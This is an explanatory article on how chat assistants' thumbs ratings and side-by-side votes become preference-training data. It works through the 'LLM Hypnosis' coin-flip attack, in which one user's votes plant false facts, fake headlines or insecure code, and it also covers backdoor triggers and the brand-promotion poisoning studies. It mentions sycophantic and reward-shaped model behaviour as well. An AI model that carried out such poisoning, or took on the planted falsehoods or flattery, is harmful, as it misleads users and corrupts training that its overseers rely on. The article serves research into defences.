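# Manipulating User Ratings and Preference Feedback Collected from Deployed Chat Assistants

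## How a chat user's rating becomes training data

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the chat assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have buttons beneath their answers that let users mark an answer as good or bad (a thumbs rating). Some assistants also sometimes show two answers to the same prompt and ask the user to pick the better one (a side-by-side comparison). Both are forms of preference feedback. Companies use this feedback to see how well a product works, and some also use it for preference training, which means adjusting the model to give more answers like those people rated well and fewer like those they rated badly.

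This last use gives the public some influence over the model. Anyone with an account can rate answers, and the company serves the retrained model to everybody, so one person's ratings can in principle change the answers other users receive. Someone may do this on purpose by praising false or harmful answers, which researchers call preference poisoning. Honest users can also distort a model unintentionally, for instance by rewarding flattery over accuracy.

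Each assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes. For preference training, companies have traditionally hired annotators to compare answers under written guidelines. Users who tap thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate answers for their own reasons, without having read any guidelines.

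### What the buttons record

In Gemini, a signed-in user clicks "Good response" or "Bad response" and can then choose a reason, write a comment or attach uploaded files, as Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains. Google adds the associated conversation to the rating either way. For AI Studio, Google's site for developers to try its models, the company's *Feedback* policy lists the stored fields in more detail: the prompts and answers, any uploaded files, the rating and comments, which model wrote the answer, and the settings it ran with. After a side-by-side vote, Google also keeps every answer the user saw, including the rejected one, so the record contains what a training method that learns from pairs needs.

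When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic likewise stores the whole conversation, along with the user's custom styles and preferences, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat.

ChatGPT's feedback interface has changed. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documented the May 2023 version, in which clicking a thumb opened a text window, and users who asked for a second answer could mark it as better, worse or the same. A year later, ready-made categories had replaced the text window, and ChatGPT sometimes asked users to choose between two answers. One early version of this request read, "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained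 that the two answers were sometimes almost identical and sometimes both wrong. When both are wrong, a vote looks in the data like a preference for a wrong answer. Another forum post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, contains a different wording, "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." In that case, the vote seems to be used to compare two versions of the model.

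### Ratings and the opt-out from training

Users of all three assistants can opt out of having their chats used for training, but rating an answer can undo that choice for that conversation. OpenAI states this most directly. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns people who have opted out that if they give feedback, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to it.

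A Gemini user who turns off the "Keep activity" setting and sends no feedback keeps future chats out of model improvement. If the same user rates an answer, Google collects the rating and surrounding context, including the user's chats from the last 24 hours and any files or connected-app data in them. According to the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, trained reviewers read this material, Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technology, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

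Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years and reserves the right to train on them, without making that right conditional on the user's training setting. Anthropic and OpenAI leave business customers' chats out of training by default, but Anthropic treats use of the thumbs button in its commercial products as permission to train on the chats, and OpenAI lists feedback in its developer Playground as one way for customers to opt in.

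Google and Anthropic both separate ratings from users' identities. Google does this for feedback it has reviewed, and Anthropic does it before using the feedback. This protects users' privacy, but it may also make it harder to notice later that one person cast several hundred of the votes in a training set, unless the company checks for this before removing the identities.

All these policies allow companies to train on user feedback without requiring it, and some companies have done so. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 partly on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, to reduce the model's fabrications. Meta has published an account of the whole process, from a user's click to the changes in a model's weights.

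### Who rates, and how rarely

Users of Meta AI can press and hold an answer to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports hearts on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. Ratings were also rare among Google's own programmers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, for a random sample of 372 developers who used it regularly. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns of conversation (0.6%), and these ratings fell in about 120 of some 6,300 conversations (2%). Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to motivation, because people at work do not want to stop and rate answers.

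Surveys suggest that users rate answers more often than logs show. Of the 526 ChatGPT users whom Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed in May 2023, 76% had given a thumbs rating at some point, and 53% of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The two measures differ partly because someone who rates one answer in each session of twenty counts as a frequent rater in a survey, while a log shows ratings on only 5% of that person's answers. People also overstate how often they give feedback, and the researchers had screened part of their sample with a question about giving feedback. They warn that their respondents do not represent any wider group. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had worked with AI or data-science tools beyond casual exploration before they tried ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs.

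Like the raters, the rated answers aren't typical. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations with the assistant, and people often gave them as a friendly way to end a chat. Training data built from hearts therefore overrepresents friendly and emotional chats.

### Training a reward model on ratings

During preference training the model writes a great many new answers, far more than people could grade. Engineers get around this with a reward model, a second model that learns from past ratings to predict what score people would give. For side-by-side choices the usual starting assumption is

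$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the user picked, $y_l$ the one the user rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Two equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

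A heart or a thumb rates one message without comparing it to a rejected alternative, so Han and colleagues trained their model to predict how likely a message is to receive a heart. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the answer, and a label for whether it received a heart. Because hearts are so rare, they oversampled them until one example in ten had a heart. This raises the weight of each heart about a hundredfold relative to an unmarked message. Someone trying to manipulate Meta's model would therefore compete mainly with other users' hearts, and hardly at all with the far more numerous unmarked messages.

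The team then trained a version of Llama, Meta's language model, using the new reward model for hearts together with two built on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Llama wrote four answers to each prompt, the relevant reward model scored them, and training pushed Llama towards the highest-scoring answer, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. One round took a day or two on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. The weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) stayed fixed while the weight for hearts varied. Finally, Meta ran an A/B test, giving each version to a random group of users.

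| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows an unintended effect of training on the ratings. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people give hearts when they leave. The reward model learned this pattern, and the aggressive version began saying goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished talking. At a weight of 0.1, this twofold difference in ratings nearly tripled how often the model used "bye".

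Han and colleagues also noticed that users seldom reward even appropriate refusals, so the ratings are biased against safety. They tried filtering out such data but gained little. They left hostile examples in the training set and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar method, in which several reward signals score each answer and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because its answers flattered users.

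### Training directly on ratings with DPO and KTO

A company can also skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on recorded preferences without reinforcement learning, the trial-and-score procedure that Meta and OpenAI use. Their method, DPO, takes pairs, as a side-by-side vote produces them, and minimises this quantity, the loss:

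$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. $r_\theta$ measures how much more probable an answer has become. It is 0 if the probability hasn't changed, about 0.69 if it has doubled, and negative if it has fallen. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data set $D$. The loss falls as $r_\theta$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $r_\theta$ for the rejected one.

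A thumbs rating concerns a single answer, and DPO cannot use it as it stands. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for this case. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

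$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

The value $v$ measures how well the current model fits that rating. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight desirable and undesirable examples, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies; both equal 1 by default. $\beta$, usually 0.1, controls how quickly the value levels off. The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current model and the frozen copy, which is the average of $r_\theta$ over the answers the current model might give to the prompt. It measures how far the model has moved overall from the frozen copy. In practice, engineers estimate it from mismatched prompts and answers in the same batch.

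Suppose a user asks a question, likes the answer and clicks thumbs-up, and the model had a 10% chance of giving exactly that answer. Before training, the current model and the frozen copy are identical, so $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both 0, $v$ is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.5. Training raises the answer's probability to 40%, and the probabilities of the other possible answers shrink in proportion. Then $r_\theta = \log 4 \approx 1.39$ and $z_0 \approx 0.31$. Multiplying the difference of 1.08 by 0.1 and applying the logistic function gives $v = 0.527$, so the loss falls to 0.473. If the user had clicked thumbs-down, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.527, and training would have lowered the answer's probability instead. Subtracting $z_0$ keeps the model from lowering the loss through general drift, because the loss stays at 0.5 if $z_0$ rises as fast as $r_\theta$.

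Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that examples with a very large positive or negative $r_\theta - z_0$ have almost no influence on the weights, and argued that KTO therefore ignores some mislabelled data. With the default settings, a difference of 60 in either direction cuts a rating's effect on the weights to about a hundredth of its initial strength. This protection against false ratings is incomplete because $r_\theta$ measures change since training began. At the first step it is 0 for every answer, even an absurd one, so a dishonest thumbs-up starts at full strength. Its effect shrinks only if the rest of the data has meanwhile made that answer much less probable.

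When desirable examples are ten times rarer than undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a $\lambda_D$ of 10 to 15, which makes each thumbs-up count for that much more in training. They designed KTO expecting good-or-bad labels to be weaker than pairs but cheaper and more plentiful. In their tests, it matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

### Choosing between candidate models

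Ratings can influence a product even if no model is trained on them. OpenAI gives a promising candidate model to a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns before deciding whether to launch it. Han and colleagues found that their reward model could predict the outcome of such a test. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They propose using the score, alongside other checks, to block a release before any user sees it.

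The margins in these tests can be small. Each version in Meta's A/B test answered a million prompts. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts and the moderate version about 1,097, and that difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034). One person with a few dozen accounts could produce 97 hearts. But Meta assigns users to versions at random, and hearts spread evenly over the versions would barely change the comparison, so the manipulator would first have to guess from the style of the answers which version each account had received.

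### What a user controls, and why abuse looked difficult

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) formalizes which parts of training an ordinary user controls. Each training record consists of a prompt, an answer and a label. The user writes the prompt and chooses the label, and the model writes the answer. The user has no control over the other raters, how ratings are mixed with other data, the loss or the weights on the reward signals, and does not learn whether the company used the rating.

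The prompt gives a user more influence than it might seem, because it includes everything they typed earlier in the conversation, and they can ask for a particular kind of answer and then praise it. Still, an attacker who can write training examples directly has much more influence, and Hillel and colleagues name the restricted interface as one reason companies and researchers regarded user feedback as low-risk.

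Dilution also limited a single user's influence. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes traffic in mid-2025. If ChatGPT's users rated one message in a thousand, as Meta's do, OpenAI would collect about 2.5 million ratings a day, and a person who submitted 500 would account for one in 5,000. Dilution only helps on subjects that many people vote on, and a manipulator may be the only voter on an obscure one. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that even when more people vote against an answer, a model trained to the optimum with DPO can still favour it if the frozen copy favoured it strongly enough. For example, with $\beta = 1$, if the model used to give an answer three times as often as its rival and people voted 60–40 against it, the trained model would still give it twice as often.

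The remaining reason was the widely held view among researchers that preference training alters a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse, but not its factual knowledge. Meta's experience seems to fit this view, since Han and colleagues found that training on hearts mainly made the assistant more cheerful. But they also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it would have done little to guard against pleasant falsehoods. Earlier studies of poisoned preference data could not show whether ordinary users could change a model's factual knowledge because, as Hillel and colleagues point out, those studies typically gave the attacker control of both the prompt and the answer.

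## One user's votes that teach a model false facts: the "LLM Hypnosis" experiments

Hilel and colleagues tested whether an attacker who could only submit prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could change what a model tells other users. They tried it with an invented animal, fake financial news and insecure code.

### Getting the model to give the false answer

A rating can only strengthen or weaken an answer that the model has given, and a model asked about a "wag" won't describe a jungle animal on its own. The attacker could order it to do so and then rate the answer highly, but the researchers chose a less direct prompt, which asks the model to flip a coin. On heads, the model should reply that Wag is an animal from the African jungle that forms close bonds with its family group. On tails, it should reply that Wag is a popular dog-walking app, which is true. The prompt forbids any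 explanation and can end with the question "What is Wag?"

The attacker clicks thumbs-up when the animal appears and thumbs-down when the app does, then repeats this. The false sentence came from the attacker's prompt, but it enters the training data as the model's own answer, with a user's approval.

A language model can't flip a coin, but the instruction to do so roughly works because the model picks each fragment of text at random according to its probabilities. The two sentences first differ at their third word, "an" or "a", so the random choice of that word in effect decides which sentence the model copies.

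On their conference poster, Hilel and colleagues report how often three models gave the false answer to the attack prompt. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, did so 68% of the time; Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 47%; and OpenAI's GPT-5, 43%. The GPT-5 figure shows that this step of the attack works on a commercial model, but it doesn't measure the effect of retraining, which only OpenAI could carry out.

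The attacker wants the falsehood to reach people who ask a plain question that doesn't mention a coin. This can happen because the same weights produce every answer, so training on one prompt also changes the answers to similar prompts. The poster therefore recommends an attack prompt that resembles the question other people will ask. Its "Flip + Q" variant increases the resemblance by adding "What is Wag?" to the end of the coin-flip prompt.

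### Why the odds should be close to even

The poster also recommends that the model give the false answer with a noticeable probability, but not every time. A toy model with two possible answers shows why.

Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$. Training shifts the balance between them, which is easiest to follow as the log-odds $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The attacker gives a thumbs-up to every false answer and a thumbs-down to every true one. Under KTO, the training method for single thumbs ratings, both votes push $s$ upwards. The push from a thumbs-up on the false answer is proportional to $1-p$, and the push from a thumbs-down on the true answer is proportional to $p$. Since the false answer turns up in a fraction $p$ of the conversations, the average push per vote is proportional to

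$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$, 0.18 when $p = 0.9$ and about 0.02 when $p = 0.99$. If an attacker orders the model to call the wag an animal, it complies nearly every time, so $p$ is close to 1. The thumbs-up then rewards an answer the model was already almost certain to give, and can barely raise its probability. When $p$ is 0.01, the false answer almost never appears, and a thumbs-down on the true answer barely changes the probabilities.

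The coin flip does not have to be fair to get close to the maximum. The formula gives 0.49 at GPT-5's 43% and 0.44, or 87% of the maximum, at Zephyr's 68%. A prompt that produces the false answer between about 28% and 72% of the time gets at least 80% of the maximum.

The coin flip works because of the factor $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a thumbs-up on an answer that had a 50% chance and 0.01 for one that had a 99% chance. The same click therefore has fifty times the effect on the first answer. The researchers instead attribute the coin flip's success to the log-ratio $r_\theta$, which they say starts near zero for these answers, where KTO gives ratings the most influence. But $r_\theta$ measures change since training began, so it starts at zero for every answer. With KTO's default settings, a rating's influence at that point is 0.025 whether the answer had a 50% or a 99% chance.

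The recorded votes also keep their effect as training continues. Suppose half of the attacker's records are praised false answers and half are rejected true ones. As $p$ rises, each thumbs-up has less effect and each thumbs-down has more, so the average effect stays at $\frac{1}{2}(1-p) + \frac{1}{2}p = \frac{1}{2}$. KTO's own damping hardly matters until an answer has become enormously more or less probable.

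The formula assumes an attacker who votes on every answer. Someone who votes only when the false answer appears gets a push of $1-p$ per vote, so each vote has more effect when the false answer is rarer, but at $p = 0.01$ that person needs about a hundred answers for every vote. The toy model also doesn't predict how much of the shift carries over from the coin-flip prompt to an ordinary question, which only an experiment can measure.

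### How the researchers trained and tested

A script, rather than human voters, assembled the training records and attached the label that the attacker's rule called for. In the basic design, the researchers used KTO to train models of about 7 billion weights on 2,000 examples, 200 of which carried dishonest votes. At 30 seconds a vote, one person could cast those 200 votes in under two hours.

The other 1,800 examples came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and graded answers, and stood in for honest feedback. Most of the published settings are for Zephyr-7B-beta. The researchers trained it with LoRA, a common technique that adds a small set of new weights to a model and trains only those. They went through the data once in batches of 33, which took about 60 updates and less than an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip.

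The main test was multiple choice. The model read a question such as "Which of the following statements about Wag is correct?" and had to choose between a false statement that the attacker had promoted and a harmless one. The researchers got the harmless statements by asking a model to describe a wag. Some of the false statements came from the same list that the researchers used to build the training data, so the test partly measured whether the model recognised sentences it had seen in training.

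The paper's appendix is unclear about what the poisoned records contained. Its example records include the full coin-flip prompt, but elsewhere it describes records that pair the bare question "What is Wag?" with the jungle-animal answer and a thumbs-up. An ordinary user could hardly produce such a record, because the model would not give that answer to the bare question. If some runs used these records, the attacker in those runs could do more than an ordinary chat user can.

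### What the models learned

The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picked the attacker's option. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of picking it increased, which makes it easier to compare results with different starting points.

| Attacker's option | Before training | After training | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wag is a jungle animal | 5% | 51% | 20-fold |
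| The same, with the question appended to the coin flip | 5% | 65% | 35-fold |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 80.7% | 8-fold |
| The same, diluted with honest ratings 1:100 | 34% | 73% | 5-fold |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% | at least 36-fold |

The wag result is a large shift, but calling it a belief would overstate it. Before training, the model chose the harmless description over the jungle animal 19 times out of 20. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so choosing the animal 51% of the time shows no real preference, and choosing it 65% of the time shows a moderate one.

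For the news test, the researchers wrote four false headlines. In one, Apple cancels production of the iPhone 17 after a supply-chain breach in Taiwan. In the others, the S&P 500 share index falls 9% in a day, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 1.5 percentage points in an emergency meeting, and US unemployment jumps to 10.4%. As before, the prompts paired the headline with heads and an ordinary sentence on the same subject with tails, such as a description of the tools the Federal Reserve uses to manage the economy.

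Training moved the odds less here than for the wag, even though 80.7% looks like the strongest result in the table. The headlines started from 34%, presumably because they sound plausible and a model cannot rule out events after its training data ends. Fake news is still worrying because an attacker has less resistance to overcome. Hilel and colleagues give 86.7% instead of 80.7% on their poster.

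For the code test, the attacker asks for a Python program that contacts Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. On heads, the program should include the setting `verify=False`, which turns off the check that the server really belongs to the exchange. Someone who controls part of the network could then impersonate the exchange and read whatever the program sends. On tails, the model should write the program as it normally would. The multiple-choice version offered three answers, so 53% is well above the 33% expected from guessing.

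The researchers write that a few hundred poisoned examples are enough to shift the model's coding, but the 53% result came from a run with 2,000 dishonest votes, which made up 40% of its 5,000 examples. In a separate test, 60% of the programs the model wrote itself contained the flaw.

The poisoned models did about as well as before on TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of a widely used general-knowledge exam. A company's routine benchmarks would therefore not detect this kind of poisoning, because they contain no questions about wags and don't check whether generated programs verify certificates. A hundred questions can't rule out a small loss in general performance, but there is no obvious reason the attack would cause one.

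### More honest feedback did little to weaken the attack

In the diluted news experiment, the researchers mixed in a hundred honest examples for every poisoned one, and the model still picked the fake headline 73% of the time, down from 80.7% without dilution. Hilel and colleagues conclude that the effect grows with the absolute number of dishonest votes and that adding ordinary data doesn't remove it. Dilution weakened the attack, but much less than one would expect if only the share of poisoned examples mattered.

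The training procedure makes this plausible. The model went through the data once, and each example contributed one thirty-third of one update to the weights. Two hundred poisoned examples therefore contribute about six updates' worth of training, whether the dataset has 2,000 examples or 20,000. Extra honest examples add more updates but don't remove the poisoned ones. They weaken the attack only if they push the same answers in the opposite direction, and honest feedback on cooking or homework does not concern wags.

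The argument depends on the company using every rating it collects. If the company draws a fixed number of ratings from the pool, the share of dishonest ratings does matter. A sample of 2,000 ratings from a pool with one dishonest rating for every 100 honest ones would contain only about 20 that are dishonest.

The researchers also report that adding honest data made the poisoned behaviour carry over better to prompts without the coin flip. This is surprising, and the toy model doesn't explain it. Perhaps a model trained mostly on coin-flip prompts ties what it learns to coin flips, while more varied data leads it to apply the lesson more widely. If the effect is real, mixing in more honest feedback would not make a company safer.

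Dishonest votes would be much more diluted in a commercial system than at 1:100. If ChatGPT receives an estimated 2.5 million ratings a day, 200 dishonest votes would be one in 12,500, about 125 times more dilute. That would make little difference on a subject nobody else rates if the number of dishonest votes matters rather than their share. Whether the pattern holds over two more orders of magnitude is an open question. Other experiments on poisoned training data also bear on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more.

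### Choosing a falsehood and volunteering it

People who ask a chat assistant about wags don't choose from a list of answers, so the researchers also asked open questions, such as "What is Wag?", and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge the answers. GPT-4o gave one score for repeating the attacker's claims and another for subtler influence, such as a suspicious tone. The combined score weighted them 70 to 30, and an answer counted as poisoned at 0.4 or higher, so a suspicious tone alone was not enough.

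In these tests, the invented facts hardly appeared until half of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, and then in only 16% of answers. That would take 5,000 dishonest votes, or about 42 hours at 30 seconds each. On their poster, Hilel and colleagues give 11% for the wag and 8% for the fake news, both at large volumes of training data. The scoring may overstate the effect, because GPT-4o was instructed to count as poison any claim that treats an invented thing as real.

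The coin-flip prompt probably explains much of the gap between the multiple-choice and open-question results. The prompt contains both sentences, so the only uncertain step is which one the model starts. Once it has written "Wag is an", it copies the rest almost perfectly, and in the toy model, praise for a near-certain step changes little. The votes therefore mostly train the model to pick one of two statements it can see. The multiple-choice test requires the same skill, but an open question requires the model to produce the jungle animal with no sentence to copy, which the votes have hardly trained.

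If this explanation is right, insecure code should carry over better, and it did. When the coin-flip prompt asks for a program, the model writes most of it as usual and at one point either adds `verify=False` or leaves it out. The same choice comes up when an ordinary user asks for such a program. The setting is also common in published Python code, so the model already knows it and sometimes has reason to use it, and the votes only need to make it more likely.

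The practical danger therefore differs between the three cases. An attacker with a few hundred votes seems unlikely to make a chat assistant tell strangers about a made-up animal. Making it favor one of several answers it might have given anyway, such as a less safe setting, looks considerably easier. It might be just as easy to influence which brand it recommends or which side it takes on a disputed question, but the researchers tested neither.

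The multiple-choice danger also exists in ordinary use, in a milder form. People often give a chat assistant options themselves, for example by pasting a rumour and asking whether it is true. A model that has learned to prefer the rumour to a dull alternative could confirm it, even if it would never mention the rumour unprompted.

### The revised version and DPO

The researchers first posted the paper in July 2025, when they had trained only with KTO. They listed the experiment's narrow scope as a limitation, since it covered two factual prompts, four headlines and one programming flaw on a single model. They also acknowledged that other preference-training methods might behave differently. The revised version adds the free-form tests and experiments with DPO, and has a new subtitle, *Characterizing the Fragility of RLHF Against Unprivileged Knowledge Injection* (RLHF is reinforcement learning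 from human feedback). Co-first author Bhagwat's page lists a poster presentation at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference.

In the new abstract, Hilel and colleagues write that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, and conclude that the vulnerability is not specific to one loss. But the DPO effect was much weaker, so the results support the narrower claim that the attack isn't confined to KTO.

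The toy model does not predict this weakness. DPO needs a pair, which an attacker could supply through a side-by-side comparison if one answer is false and the other true. Two independent answers to the coin-flip prompt differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, the same expression as before, so the coin flip is just as useful here. At the start of training, and with the same $\beta$, the expected push per comparison is twice that of a KTO vote. The cause must be something the toy model leaves out, such as the way the pairs were built, the training settings, or how well a learned preference carries over to other prompts. Until someone finds it, a company should not assume that training on side-by-side votes is safer than training on thumbs ratings.

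The new abstract also describes the changes as durable updates to the model's knowledge. The changes do outlast the conversation, unlike an instruction typed into a chat. But the experiments end with tests of the newly trained model, without the further training that any commercial model would go through, so how long the changes would last in a product is unknown. The word "knowledge" also fits the multiple-choice scores better than the free-form ones.

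### From the experiment to a commercial model

The honest feedback in the experiments was easy for the attack to overcome. UltraFeedback's grades come from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rather than from people using a product. Zephyr-7B-beta had already been through preference training on UltraFeedback before its release. Honest examples that the model has already learned from change it little, which may be one reason adding more of them did so little against the attack. Real feedback would be noisier, and on a popular subject some of it would directly contradict the attacker.

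Commercial models are also much larger than 7 billion weights and know more, which might make a fact harder to overwrite but might also help them learn faster from a few examples. The GPT-5 result doesn't help here, because it concerns only whether the model follows the coin-flip prompt.

Meta and OpenAI have also used reward models or reward signals, whereas the researchers trained directly on the labels. A reward model could learn from dishonest votes to favour answers that mention the jungle animal. But in Meta's procedure, the reward model scores only answers that Llama has written, so this preference would have no effect if none of them mentioned the animal. Votes for insecure code could influence training more easily, because a model occasionally writes such code unprompted and the reward model would then favour it. No one has tried the coin-flip attack on a pipeline of this kind.

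The experiment also does not include any filtering. Two hundred nearly identical prompts about coin flips from one account would be obvious to anyone who looked, and the researchers concede that companies may already remove such data without saying so. An attacker could vary the wording or spread the votes over many accounts, but the researchers did not measure how well the attack would survive a filter. They contacted the major providers about the vulnerability before publishing.

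No independent replication or formal reply seems to have appeared. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against hidden backdoors and secret loyalties, nevertheless lists the idea among the few attacks on the later stages of training that need no access to a company's internal systems. It describes how an attacker could gradually shift a model's behaviour by repeatedly eliciting biased or ideological answers and giving them thumbs-up ratings. The report presents this as a possibility and includes no experiment of its own.

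## Attacks by people who can write or relabel preference data

Hilel and colleagues contrast their single-user attack with earlier ones, mostly from 2023 and 2024, that required privileged access to the training data. The attackers in those experiments could write answers, reverse other people's votes, or work on the company's annotation team. The experiments measured how much poisoned data it takes to change a model, and some of the results also apply to people who can only type prompts and vote.

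Several of these attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a specific word or phrase, called the trigger. Backdoors are hard to notice because the model behaves normally in tests without the trigger.

### Writing the answers

An attacker has the most freedom when they can add complete records to a preference dataset, each with a prompt, two answers and a vote. Outsiders can sometimes do this because many developers save money by training on public datasets.

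In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably, without using a trigger. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrite good answers to mention the subject in the desired tone, then added these as winners over answers that people had rejected. In other added pairs, an answer with the desired tone beat one with the opposite tone. They added 2,000 pairs to 44,000 helpfulness comparisons published by Anthropic (4.6%), and 3,500 to the 349,000 pairs of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (1%), which takes its preferences from Reddit votes.

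They then trained a reward model on the mixture. The language model, FLAN-T5 XXL with 11 billion weights, wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained to imitate the one with the highest score. After three rounds, the attack worked in 18 of 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset, meaning that the desired mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. Favourable mentions appeared in at least 95% of answers for all six names on the Anthropic data and for four of the six on the Reddit data. Unfavourable mentions were harder to teach, and in five cases stayed at 3% or below. The strongest successes would also be the easiest to notice, since users would soon complain about an assistant that praises Coca-Cola whatever the question.

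Part of the experiment bears on what an attacker could do with votes alone. The language model learned to imitate the poisoned answers in a training stage called supervised fine-tuning, and the reward model later learned to prefer them. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could reach only the reward model would probably need a name that the language model already mentions in more than about 5% of its answers. A chat user who can vote but can't insert answers into the training data is roughly in that position. A voting campaign might therefore make an assistant recommend a famous soft drink more often, but would struggle to promote a brand it hardly ever mentions.

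An attacker can sometimes get answers into a dataset without unauthorized access. Anyone can post comments on Reddit and vote on them, and the Stanford dataset turns those comments and votes into preference pairs.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested how much the outcome of an attack depends on the model. They trained 22 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. In 3% of the pairs, they added a trigger to the prompt and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, insert a name such as Tesla or Starbucks into the preferred answer.

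The attack's success varied widely between models. Averaged over four names, the trigger raised the share of answers containing the name by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models weren't consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 series, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion weights, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. Without the trigger, nearly all the models mentioned the names about as often as models trained on clean data.

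The choice of trigger mattered just as much. Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla only 6 points more often when the trigger was an everyday closing question, but 94 points more often when it was an odd phrase unrelated to the conversation. Probably no clean example contained the odd phrase, so training on the clean data did not teach the model to ignore it.

Fu and colleagues also tried to make models give worse answers when a prompt contained a trigger. They added the trigger to 5% of the prompts in UltraFeedback and reversed the preference between the two answers. When the trigger was present, helpfulness as scored by a separate reward model fell by 21 to 58 points across the models, while truthfulness fell by only 2 to 20 points and honesty by less than 12. This fits the view that preference training changes style more easily than factual accuracy, although the researchers weren't trying to teach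 any particular falsehood.

Ordinary users could type a trigger into their own prompts, but they would then have to wait for the model to mention Tesla without being asked. If they asked for Tesla, the request would become part of the prompt, and the model would learn to mention Tesla when asked. The coin-flip prompt in *LLM Hypnosis* only partly solves this problem, as its weak results on open questions show.

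### Reversing other people's votes

A label-flipping attack reverses some of the recorded preferences without changing the prompts or answers. It adds no suspicious text, but the attacker must be able to edit the dataset.

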